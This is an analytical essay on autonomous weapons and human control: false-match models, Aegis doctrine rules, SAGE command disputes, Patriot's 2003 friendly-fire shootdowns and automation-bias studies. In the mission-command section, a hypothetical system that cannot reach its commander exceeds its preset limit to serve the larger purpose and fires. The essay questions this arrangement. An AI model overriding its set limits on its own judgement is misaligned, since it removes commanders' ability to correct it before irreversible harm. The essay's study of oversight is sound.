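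A simple model shows why size and time worried them. Suppose the box holds ρ trucks per square mile, r more drive in every hour, and the program mistakes any one truck for a launcher with probability p. Over an area A and a time T, the weapon examines n = ρA + rT trucks. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The figures below are invented and assume one truck for every two square miles and a 1 percent chance that the weapon mistakes any given truck for a target. Another 20 trucks enter the full box each hour, but only 10 enter the smaller one, because its boundary is half as long.

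| Search | Trucks examined | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 62 square miles, 30 minutes | 41 | 34% |
| A box half as wide, 30 minutes | 13 | 12% |
| 62 square miles, 2 hours | 71 | 51% |
| 62 square miles, 30 minutes, error rate of 0.1% | 41 | 4% |

Better recognition helps most here, but its accuracy in a particular place is the number a commander is least likely to know. The model also assumes that mistaking one truck for a launcher doesn't make mistaking another more likely. If a common type of truck resembles a launcher, the program may mistake every truck of that type, and the true risk is far higher than the model's estimate.

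When its target was close, LOCAAS arrived with more fuel and could search more ground, so a shorter flight could mean a greater risk unless the commander set a tighter boundary. On the round numbers above, the anti-ship Tomahawk's search area would have been about 15 times as large as LOCAAS's, yet the Navy fielded it. The open sea holds far fewer objects than a countryside with roads, and CAPTOR's deep water held fewer still. Whether a limit of 62 square miles is tight or reckless therefore depends on where the weapon is used.

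### Aegis doctrine statements

Aegis lets a ship's crew write limits of this kind to suit its situation. The crew enters them as doctrine statements, which, according to the US Navy training text *Fire Control Systems*, define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. Operators set the conditions, and the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized, decides whether to activate a statement that allows the ship to fire.

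Most doctrine statements don't fire anything. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the different kinds. One sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query to any aircraft in a given area. Another labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and a third removes false tracks, such as weather, from the display. Even this third kind can cause harm, because a careless filter could hide a real missile. Two further settings concern the ship's main air defence weapon, the Standard Missile (SM).

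| Setting | Who identifies the threat | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Crew | Crew |
| Semi-automatic ("Auto SM") | Program, which alerts the crew | Crew |
| Automatic ("Auto-Special") | Program | Program, unless a person halts it |

An invented rule for the automatic setting might read as follows:

> IF a track is within 30 nautical miles, on a bearing between 040 and 100 degrees,
> AND it is flying toward the ship at more than 350 knots,
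> AND it is below 15,000 feet,
> AND it has not answered the IFF query,
> THEN treat it as hostile and fire two missiles, unless the operator halts the engagement.
> This rule ends at 18:00 or after four engagements.

A hostile jet on an attack run enters the sector that afternoon. So does an airliner climbing away from a coastal airport, and its transponder, the radio that should answer identification queries, is broken.

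| Condition | Hostile jet | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 nautical miles | 28 | 26 |
| Bearing 040 to 100 degrees | 070 | 085 |
| Toward the ship at over 350 knots | 520 | 380 |
| Below 15,000 feet | 2,000 | 13,000 |
| No answer to the IFF query | No answer | No answer |

Both aircraft meet every condition, so the ship fires at both. Nothing on board has malfunctioned, and the program has followed the crew's instructions. The time limit and the cap of four engagements don't protect the airliner, because it arrives before 18:00 and is only the second target.

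In the semi-automatic setting, the crew would get an alert for each aircraft and decide whether to fire. The airliner is about four minutes from the ship and the jet just over three. The jet may release a weapon sooner, but someone probably has time to check the airline schedule, call on the radio and notice that the second aircraft is climbing steadily. Navy practice supports such checks. Kahn and colleagues describe several qualified officers and sailors working to identify each track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. People can still get it wrong, as the crew of USS Vincennes did when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They can also follow rules as crude as a program's. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, but told crews that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we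 must assume that the contact is an enemy".

The crew could also tighten the rule. A ceiling of 5,000 feet would spare the airliner, but it would also exempt an attacker at 8,000. Excluding the civil air route would spare it too, but an enemy pilot could learn to fly along the route. Raising the minimum speed to 450 knots would let slower attackers through. Limiting automatic fire to targets faster than 500 knots and lower than 200 feet would be much safer, because airliners don't fly like that. The air below 200 feet is about as empty of civilians as CAPTOR's deep water, and it is also where a sea-skimming missile leaves a crew the least time to decide. Automatic fire is therefore much easier to defend there than against a target at 13,000 feet, when the crew has four minutes to spare.

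The operator's power to halt the engagement matters too. Scharre, in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, rejected the argument that armed forces already have autonomous weapons because they have Aegis. He said a comparable weapon would be an Aegis ship put in full "auto-special" and turned toward enemy territory, with everyone off the ship. The computer would follow the same rule, but nobody would be aboard to notice an airliner and halt the engagement.

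### Whether switching on counts as deciding to attack

Under the principles Work proposed to the Pentagon in 2021, only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill, and this includes deciding to activate an autonomous weapon. Once activated, the weapon may finish the sequence on its own within its legal, geographic and time limits. Work considers the standard of human judgement met as long as the attack is tied directly to "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack".

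Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) argues that with an autonomous weapon, sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of an attack after the human has made a decision. It quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". On this view, nobody in the example decided to fire at an airliner, because the captain decided only to activate a rule.

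Work and Article 36 both consider limits necessary. Article 36 wants the law to limit target types, area, duration and the number of attacks, as the draft text under negotiation in Geneva would. It points out that a narrower target type will match fewer civilian vehicles. It wants a complete ban only on some autonomous weapons, including any that target people. But it warns against treating an off switch as a solution in itself, and it wants users to understand what will trigger the weapon in the actual circumstances of use. Work thinks a deliberate activation within suitable limits can be enough, while Article 36 also requires the user to keep meaningful control over the effects.

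Article 36's description is accurate, but it fits CAPTOR as well as LOCAAS. The officer who ordered a CAPTOR minefield did not know which submarine would set it off or when. This mattered little, because almost anything that could trigger the mine was a lawful target. Not knowing the specific target therefore can't be the whole objection. It matters more whether something other than a lawful target could match the limits.

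LOCAAS is a problem for Work's position because the Pentagon refused to field it even though a person would have launched it deliberately, with limits on target type, area and time. Work fairly presents the refusal as evidence of American caution, but it also means that activation within limits was not good enough in his own best example. His fourth principle helps explain why. It requires anyone who authorises an attack to know enough about the weapon, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. A commander who sends a weapon to search 62 square miles of countryside may not know enough at launch, and is less likely to know enough an hour later.

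Work also argues that critics ask for more supervision than anyone ever required of unguided weapons. An artillery crew often can't see who is standing where the shell will land, but they know where and when it will land, and an observer can check the spot just before they fire. The user of a searching weapon also gives up the choice of where and when it strikes, so the comparison supports his argument only when the search is short and the area is small or well watched.

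### "Command" instead of "control"

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue against requiring "meaningful human control" at all, because it implies constant oversight and an ability to intervene, which an enemy can defeat by jamming the communications link. They would instead apply mission command, an established practice in Western armies, to machines. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the risks to accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. The commander keeps authority over the mission and remains accountable for it.

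Hepworth and colleagues use a medical evacuation as their worked example. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery, to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the change partway through, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success.

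The invented airliner is a harder test. Suppose the captain replaces the if-then rule with an intent: protect the ship, do not harm civil aircraft, and ask before firing at anything doubtful. A capable system might do better with this than with the rule, because it could consider the steady climb and the nearby airport, which the rule ignored, and flag the airliner to the crew. Both this example and the fictional evacuation assume that the program can weigh such clues reliably.

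The difficulty comes when the system requests permission and nobody answers in time. If it behaves like the vehicle, it exceeds its limit to serve the larger purpose and fires to protect the ship. A commander can tell a vehicle on a detour to turn round, but nothing the commander decides after the missile has hit can help the passengers. Jamming is also a weaker reason to delegate on a ship than for a vehicle behind a hill, because the ship's operator sits a few metres from the system.

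One fix would be to let the system use the captain's intent only to hold fire. It could spare an aircraft that met the captain's conditions but looked civilian, and could never fire on one that fell outside them. That would protect the airliner, but it might also protect an attacker imitating one. The captain would have to say in advance which mistake to risk if nobody answered, and that instruction would be another if-then rule.

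## Which commander holds the authority to fire

On an Aegis ship, one captain commands the radar, the computer and the missiles. On land, an air defence network can stretch across a continent, and any of several headquarters might give the order to fire. Before computers, distance largely determined which one did. A general who heard about a raid by telephone, minutes late, could not direct each gun and fighter, so officers near the radar did. If a computer shows the general the same tracks as the local crew at almost the same moment, the general can make those decisions instead. Automation can therefore move authority from one group to another, even if a human still makes every decision to fire.

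The US Air Force first did this on a large scale with SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a computer network built in the 1950s to defend against Soviet bombers.

### The argument over automation, 1951 to 1953

At the end of 1950, the United States was building a network of 75 radar stations, and some critics thought the defences would stop at most 5 to 30 percent of attacking bombers. In August 1951, a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that it knew of no single invention that would solve the problem, but expected high-speed digital computers to help. In the summer of 1952, about 30 scientists reviewed the work and concluded that even the planned defences could destroy no more than 20 percent of the attackers. They thought a system with automatic communications, earlier warning and better interceptors and missiles might destroy 60 to 70 percent,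 according to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, a formerly secret history from the Air Force's Air Defense Command.

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence able to stop 25 percent of attacking bombers was already highly capable. The Germans had lost only 6 to 8 percent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. Vandenberg preferred to spend the money on forces that could strike Soviet airfields. The comparison with 1940 was weak, because the Germans had to keep coming back and their losses added up, while a single nuclear raid might be enough. But the scientists' target of stopping 70 percent would also let 30 of every 100 bombers through. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that August, which overcame most of the opposition in Washington. In October the National Security Council approved automation as part of a programme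 costing about $20 billion over five years.

By then the Air Force had chosen between two designs that put command at different levels. The University of Michigan's design would have left control of the air battle to about 25 local direction centres. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wanted to place it in fewer than ten control centres. Air Defense Command, which would have to use the system in combat, preferred Michigan's. Its commander, Benjamin Chidlaw, praised the Michigan design's "optimum application of human judgment" and called Lincoln's "rather nebulous", according to *The Emerging Shield* (Schaffel, 1991), the Air Force's official history.

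The Air Force dropped the Michigan design in the spring of 1953, apparently for reasons that had little to do with command. MIT's president had offered to withdraw from air defence work altogether, and Schaffel writes that the Air Force had invested too much in MIT's laboratory to let that happen. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes a longer rivalry between the laboratories around MIT and those that worked with Michigan. Volmar argues that SAGE grew out of a series of decisions in which problems and solutions arose separately and came together by chance. A dispute over research contracts thus partly determined the level at which Americans would direct an air battle. The design later became less centralised than the 1953 comparison suggested. A 1955 plan had 32 direction centres, each running the fighting in its own sector, with eight combat centres above them.

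### What the computer did and what the crews kept

Under the old manual system, each radar site ran its own interceptions. Operators watched their screens, telephoned neighbouring sites and marked aircraft in grease pencil on a plexiglass board. In SAGE, the radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into one picture with the position, speed and heading of each track. The computer did most of the tracking, but officers at the consoles still decided which weapon to send against which track, and they could now direct weapons across several states. The computer then helped them guide the weapon to its target.

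SAGE sent a fighter its orders as intercept data, which the network could transmit automatically. It also sent orders to BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile. On 7 August 1958, an engineer in Kingston, New York, pressed a button, and a BOMARC took off from Cape Canaveral, about 1,000 miles away, toward a simulated bomber. SAGE steered the later version of BOMARC until the missile's own radar found the target. A pilot sent after the wrong aircraft might have noticed an airline's markings and held fire. BOMARC had no pilot to check the target, so a mistake at the direction centre was much more likely to end in a shootdown.

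A study by RAND, a research organisation that also trained SAGE's operators, found that experienced air defence crews quickly tried to work around the central computer. Schaffel quotes its finding that they did so out of habit and confusion, not malice. They also had some reason to doubt the equipment, because the early computers could follow about 100 tracks instead of the 400 specified.

### The Army's case against central control

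The Army's Nike missile batteries defended individual cities and bases, while Air Force fighters covered the wide areas between them. A fighter chasing a bomber could follow it into airspace that a Nike battery was defending. Fighter crews believed that Army gunners shot at anything in the air, "sorting them out on the ground later". In 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put both services' air defences under a joint command led by an Air Force general. In December 1955 the command's staff began planning for SAGE to assign targets to each Army battery.

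Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, who led the Army's anti-aircraft forces, refused to go along with this. He argued that if an enemy jammed SAGE's radars or cut its communications, the Army would have no adequate way to divide targets among its batteries. He added that Nike missiles reached their targets very quickly and that a battery could switch targets almost at once, but would lose this advantage while waiting for orders. He welcomed warnings and target information from the Air Force, but wrote that "detailed control will most certainly degrade" the weapons. General Earle Partridge, the joint commander, replied that the country might never have enough firepower to stop every bomber, so it had to avoid wasting weapons.

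Suppose four batteries face four bombers and each battery has time to engage one. If each picks a bomber at random, the chance that nobody picks a particular bomber is (3/4)⁴, or about 32 percent, so on average they engage 2.73 of the four. A centre that assigns the targets can get all four engaged, but only while its links work. If the batteries can't fire without the centre, central control engages more bombers on average only when the links work more than 68 percent of the time (2.73 ÷ 4). If the batteries can choose for themselves whenever they lose contact, central control never engages fewer on average. Real crews wouldn't choose at random, but much still depends on what a battery may do, and has practised doing, when it loses contact.

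Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, settled the dispute in June 1956 with a compromise close to that last arrangement. SAGE would control all air defence weapons, but the Army could keep Missile Master, its own computerised system for coordinating batteries, which would relay SAGE's orders. Both generals had institutional reasons for their positions, since Mickelsen feared losing Missile Master and the Air Force saw it as an expensive duplicate. Even so, the compromise kept a working local system in case the central one failed.

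The two systems could not yet communicate. SAGE sent data at 1,300 bits per second and Missile Master at 750, so engineers needed a converter, a common message format and a new program for SAGE. McMullen reports that nobody had tested them together by the end of 1957, and planners expected the first tests in late 1958 or early 1959. The first SAGE sector opened in June 1958. The Air Force had therefore won authority over the Army's targets well before it could control them electronically.

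### When the centre fails

SAGE never faced a real attack. Exercises against American bombers favoured the attackers, and Schaffel writes that electronic measures easily disabled the defences. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, says that the Air Force's tests of SAGE under combat conditions hid many of its flaws. Schaffel, the official historian, and Edwards, a critic, agree about jamming, so that part of Mickelsen's warning looks sound. Neither gives a kill rate from the exercises to compare with the 60 to 70 percent that scientists had hoped for in 1952. The Air Force also cared less about shooting down bombers than about giving its own bombers time to take off, and a jammed radar could still have served as a warning.

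Intercontinental missiles then made the centres vulnerable. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning*, a later Air Defense Command history, says that SAGE's computers stood in large concrete blockhouses above ground, and that a handful of missiles could have crippled the network before any bombers arrived. In 1959, planners proposed moving the main centres underground and listed six ways of running the battle, depending on what survived. If everything still worked, the underground centre and its subordinate sectors would share control. In the worst case, each fighter squadron would act on its own. The Air Force cancelled the underground centres in March 1960 because it lacked the money.

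It turned instead to smaller backup centres, at least 15 miles from likely targets. The original plan called for 34 computerised sites, each able to follow 40 tracks and run ten interceptions at once. In 1963 General John Gerhart, who led the joint command, pointed out that the ten sites due by mid-1965 could control only about 100 interceptions at once, which would use less than a tenth of the available weapons. If SAGE had failed at that point, most of the remaining weapons would have had no computerised centre to direct them. Local control can survive the loss of a headquarters only if the local equipment is already in place, and the money for that equipment came from the same budget as SAGE.

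### Who may identify and who may fire

The commander of an American joint force normally appoints one officer, often the senior air force commander, to run air defence over a region. That officer holds both identification authority, the right to declare a track friendly or hostile, and engagement authority, the right to order fire at it, and can delegate them separately. A battery crew might therefore be allowed to fire at hostile tracks but have to wait for someone else to declare them hostile.

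The regional commander also issues weapons control orders, which tell crews how to treat tracks that nobody has yet approved as targets.

| Order | What a crew may fire at | Who is most at risk from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | Friendly or civilian aircraft that fail to identify themselves |
| Weapons tight | Only tracks identified as hostile | People under attack from something nobody identified in time |
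| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | People nearby whom the crew could have protected |

A crew may fire at unidentified tracks under "free" but must wait under "tight". A commander can set different orders for different threats, such as "free" for drones below a certain height and "tight" for aircraft. If the weapon is in an automatic mode, someone must set it to match the order. Under "free", a track's failure to answer an electronic query can then be enough to trigger a shot, as it was for the airliner with the broken transponder.

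Headquarters can also control a battery more or less closely. Under centralised control, the battery needs approval for each engagement. Under decentralised control, it fires according to standing rules while a higher headquarters watches and steps in when necessary. A battery that has lost contact with headquarters is in "autonomous operation", which here means that its crew acts without orders from above, though they may still approve every shot by hand.

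### One track, three headquarters

Suppose a battery's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft 90 km away, flying toward the battery at 300 m/s. Any interception must happen at least 20 km out, the battery's interceptor flies at 1,000 m/s, and its equipment needs 10 seconds to react. By the same calculation as for a ship's crew, people have 203 seconds to decide, or 40 seconds if the target is a missile approaching at 1,000 m/s.

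The table shows the request passing from the battery to its battalion and then to the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign. The delays are invented, and a real request may also go through other posts.

| Level | What it can check | Delay it adds | Time left, aircraft | Time left, missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Its own radar and the electronic query | 15 s | 188 s | 25 s |
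| Battalion | Other batteries' tracks, and whether one of them is already firing | 20 s | 168 s | 5 s |
| Air operations centre | Flight plans and the positions of friendly fighters | 80 s | 88 s | −75 s |

If the aircraft is a friendly fighter returning with a damaged transponder, the battery sees only an object that doesn't answer identification signals. The battalion may see the same object from other angles. The air operations centre knows the fighter is on its way back and can say so with 88 seconds to spare, but if the target were the missile, the centre's answer would arrive 75 seconds too late.

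American commanders usually let batteries decide whether to fire at ballistic missiles but keep decisions about aircraft at a higher level. A ballistic missile leaves little time to decide, and its path looks nothing like an airliner's. Hostile aircraft are slower and much easier to mistake for friendly ones. Commanders can also move firing authority to a higher level after mistakes, as when the Air Force took over Patriot firing decisions in 2003.

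Faster computers shorten only part of the delay. Suppose the air operations centre spends 20 of its 80 seconds passing messages and the other 60 checking records and calling the fighter controllers. A better network might cut the 20 seconds to two, but the checks would still take a minute. Requests that arrive together would also have to queue, as targets do for a single operator, so a centre that serves ten batteries may need many teams, or software that does the checking.

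Commanders must also decide in advance what a battery should do if it loses its link to headquarters. If it needs approval for each shot, it will hold fire, which protects the returning fighter but also any enemy aircraft behind it. If it may fire unless told to stop, it can shoot at both. An enemy who knows which rule applies can choose whether to jam the link, either to keep the first kind of battery from firing or to prevent headquarters from stopping the second kind from firing on its own side.

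### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced a new headquarters for drones and robots called the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*) and would bring together drone operations now scattered across the forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its first purpose seems to be getting equipment to troops sooner. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) presents it as an answer to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology.

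In the American system, the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct them in operations. Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it do some of the services' work as well. US Special Operations Command already combines the two roles. It develops and buys special equipment for its troops, but regional commanders usually direct them in the field.

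According to a Pentagon memo of 30 November, officials have approved the new command's mission. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare, work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and deliver "persistent combat power". Building and sustaining drones is a supplier's job, but delivering combat power could mean either handing trained units to other commanders or sending them into battle directly.

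The memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial operating capability. It calls for talks with Congress about the new powers by 31 December 2026 and for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. If Congress doesn't act, the memo says, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let the project start, but a secretary can delegate only powers that the office already has.

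It is still unsettled who would order AutoWarCom's weapons to fire. If AutoWarCom followed the Special Operations model, a drone unit in the Pacific would take orders from the regional commander, who could delegate engagement authority to someone closer to the fighting. AutoWarCom could also keep control of some units, particularly if one central network ran drones in several regions. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command. An Army drone unit might then deal with its service, AutoWarCom and a regional commander, each of which could reasonably claim part of the decision to fire.

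Even if AutoWarCom never orders an attack, it could have the power to modify the drones it buys. A regional commander could then have full engagement authority over a group of drones while AutoWarCom decided what those drones would classify as a tank.

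## Human approval and veto during an attack

An operator at a console usually exercises engagement authority, whichever headquarters holds it, either by approving each shot or by vetoing shots that the weapon would otherwise take. Both arrangements lead to the same shots if the operator is attentive, well informed and quick. If the operator is late, distracted or unsure, the weapon follows its default, which is to hold fire when it needs approval and to fire when it is only subject to veto.

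### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an air defence system follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It correctly flags 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

| | Tracks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.9 |
| Not hostile | 990 | 19.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29.7 |

The system raises about 30 alarms, and only a third of them are real. Harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real ones. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the system classifies 98 percent of tracks correctly, but an operator who approved every alarm would fire on about 20 aircraft that posed no threat.

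The share of alarms that are real changes with the traffic, even if the equipment stays the same. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks were attackers, 85 percent of the alarms would be real, compared with only 5 percent if there were one attacker. Crews who learn to trust a system during heavy attacks may therefore trust it far too much when most of the aircraft overhead are their own.

Now suppose the operator judges 24 of the 30 alarms correctly and runs out of time for the other six. On average, two of those six are hostile. A system that waits for approval lets both attackers through. One that fires unless stopped shoots at both, and at four harmless aircraft as well. Which default is better depends on how much damage each kind of mistake would do. If p is the chance that an unanswered alarm is real, L the loss when an attacker gets through and W the loss from shooting at something harmless, then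 firing by default does less damage when

pL > (1 − p)W

If a third of the alarms are real, L has to be more than twice W. A nuclear missile easily meets that condition, but a slow reconnaissance drone doesn't if a false alarm might be an airliner.

### What an operator can add

An operator can improve on these numbers only by using information that the program did not use. Suppose the operator can call pilots by radio and look up flight plans, and so rejects nine out of ten false alarms while wrongly dismissing one real alarm in 20. The crew would then fire at about nine attackers and two harmless aircraft, instead of ten and 20. If the operator sees only the program's label and the unanswered identification query that produced it, the operator will tend to misidentify the same aircraft as the program. Getting independent information also takes time, and the target's speed and distance limit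 how much time the operator has.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They concluded that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. Their ability to question it depends partly on their superiors, because a crew that expects punishment for letting a missile through, but none for a mistaken shot the system recommended, will learn to approve the system's recommendations.

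Bode and Watts want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which might bias their reading of the evidence. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, favours heavy automation against large missile attacks, but he reached a similar view after 35 years of work on Patriot. American policy for such systems has long required "positive human control", a term that Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met if someone is at the console, even though a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice.

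### Patriot's automatic mode

An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that they had adapted the firing logic of the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computer ran the battle. That made sense for a system meant to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and other traffic, where a program is much more likely to misidentify what it detects. Its automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence a decision other than leaving the mode on or turning it off.

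When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to take part in every step. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode, though scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

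In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper that the Army's plan to rely on automatic mode would lead to trouble, drawing on research into automation and his own work with Patriot and earlier missile systems. He made the same argument to the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. The Army instead reduced crews' training and put less experienced people at the consoles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests showed Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but that operator training did not include this information. Kahn and colleagues found that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

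### The Tornado and the F-18

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent the aircraft an identification query and got no reply. According to the British defence ministry, whose account Bode and Watts quote, the aircraft's track met every criterion for such a missile and "the Patriot crew launched". The rules allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

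Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. They don't say which incidents, but the British wording fits the Tornado. If so, the Patriot crew shot down a friendly aircraft in a mode that requires human approval. Aircraft normally carry anti-radiation missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so the crew would have had reason to doubt the anti-radiation missile label if anyone had told them this.

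After the Tornado was shot down, units began keeping their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. The standby switch was not designed for this purpose, but in effect it let them require human approval for each shot instead of relying on a veto.

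On 2 April, radar interference created a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was running the engagement from battalion headquarters, wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

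The interceptor flew toward a missile that did not exist. As it approached, its own seeker began searching and detected a US Navy F-18. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft. An operator could have aborted the interceptor in flight, but only after realising that the missile track was false.

Friendly pilots had also come to see Patriot as a threat. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's instruments warned the pilot, who attacked the battery.

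American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. They hit nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F-18, killing three crew members. According to Hawley, the Army considered this 18 percent error rate unacceptable. The hypothetical operator who caught nine out of ten false alarms also made about nine right shots and two wrong ones. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that we can't tell from the error rate alone how carefully the crews checked, because the rate also depends on how many friendly aircraft were flying.

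### The reprimand and the loss of firing authority

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The evidence may well have been there, but the director had no reason to expect a launch, and would have had to notice it, work out that the track was false and stop the interceptor before it arrived.

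The board also criticised the Army for relying on "rote drills" in training, and found that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that people are very bad at this. An operator who has only watched for hours has to rebuild an understanding of the situation before intervening, which may take longer than the minute available.

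The Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. The Patriot units faced no more ballistic missiles during the invasion, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

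Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like the standby switch, it prevents automatic firing, but it does so by requiring the operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. The operator gives consent as a separate action with its own control, so an order to prepare a launcher is no longer also an order to fire.

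Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also ran a trial course built around repeated practice on hard cases and reported good results but gave no figures. Units acquired some of the equipment from the trial, but the Army made little use of the teaching method. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts at the console. In later tests of Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

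A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley is the only source for this. He himself thinks research can predict very well what kinds of mistakes people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

### The Army's default and the Navy's

Patriot has nearly the same modes as Aegis, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy used the two systems in opposite ways.

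The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question", so an operator who rejected the system's classification was going against training. The Navy preferred human decisions for Aegis and had several sailors check each track. Its training made the people on watch responsible, so an operator who rejected a classification was doing the job as taught.

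This comparison shows that equipment alone doesn't determine how useful human approval is, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer. The crew of USS Vincennes killed nearly 300 people aboard an airliner that their system had correctly shown to be climbing. Trusting the system more might have saved the airliner, although trusting it less might have saved the Tornado. The services also work in different conditions, since Patriot batteries operate in airspace where other headquarters control aircraft. Two services and a handful of disasters are too few cases to separate the effect of training from other factors.

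In both the Army and Navy cases, crews misjudged how far to rely on their equipment. Operators need to know which of the system's outputs are reliable under which conditions, because teaching them to be generally suspicious would not have fixed both cases. That knowledge takes much longer to learn than a drill.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can lead an operator to fire on a false alarm or to miss an attack because the machine raised no alarm. The Patriot shootdowns were mistakes of the first kind. After a disaster, though, it is hard to tell whether the operators relied too much on the machine or would have made the same mistake without it. Experiments can distinguish the two by changing only the machine's advice.

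For their 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with suggestions from a decision aid. Some were told the aid was human and others that it was AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected the results.

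If soldiers behave the same way, a short course could be worse than none, because it might take them from mild distrust to overconfidence without making them experts. That fits Hawley's account of Patriot crews. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Soldiers also work in teams under orders, which could make them more careful or more compliant.

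*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports experiments in which participants judged from images whether people were enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

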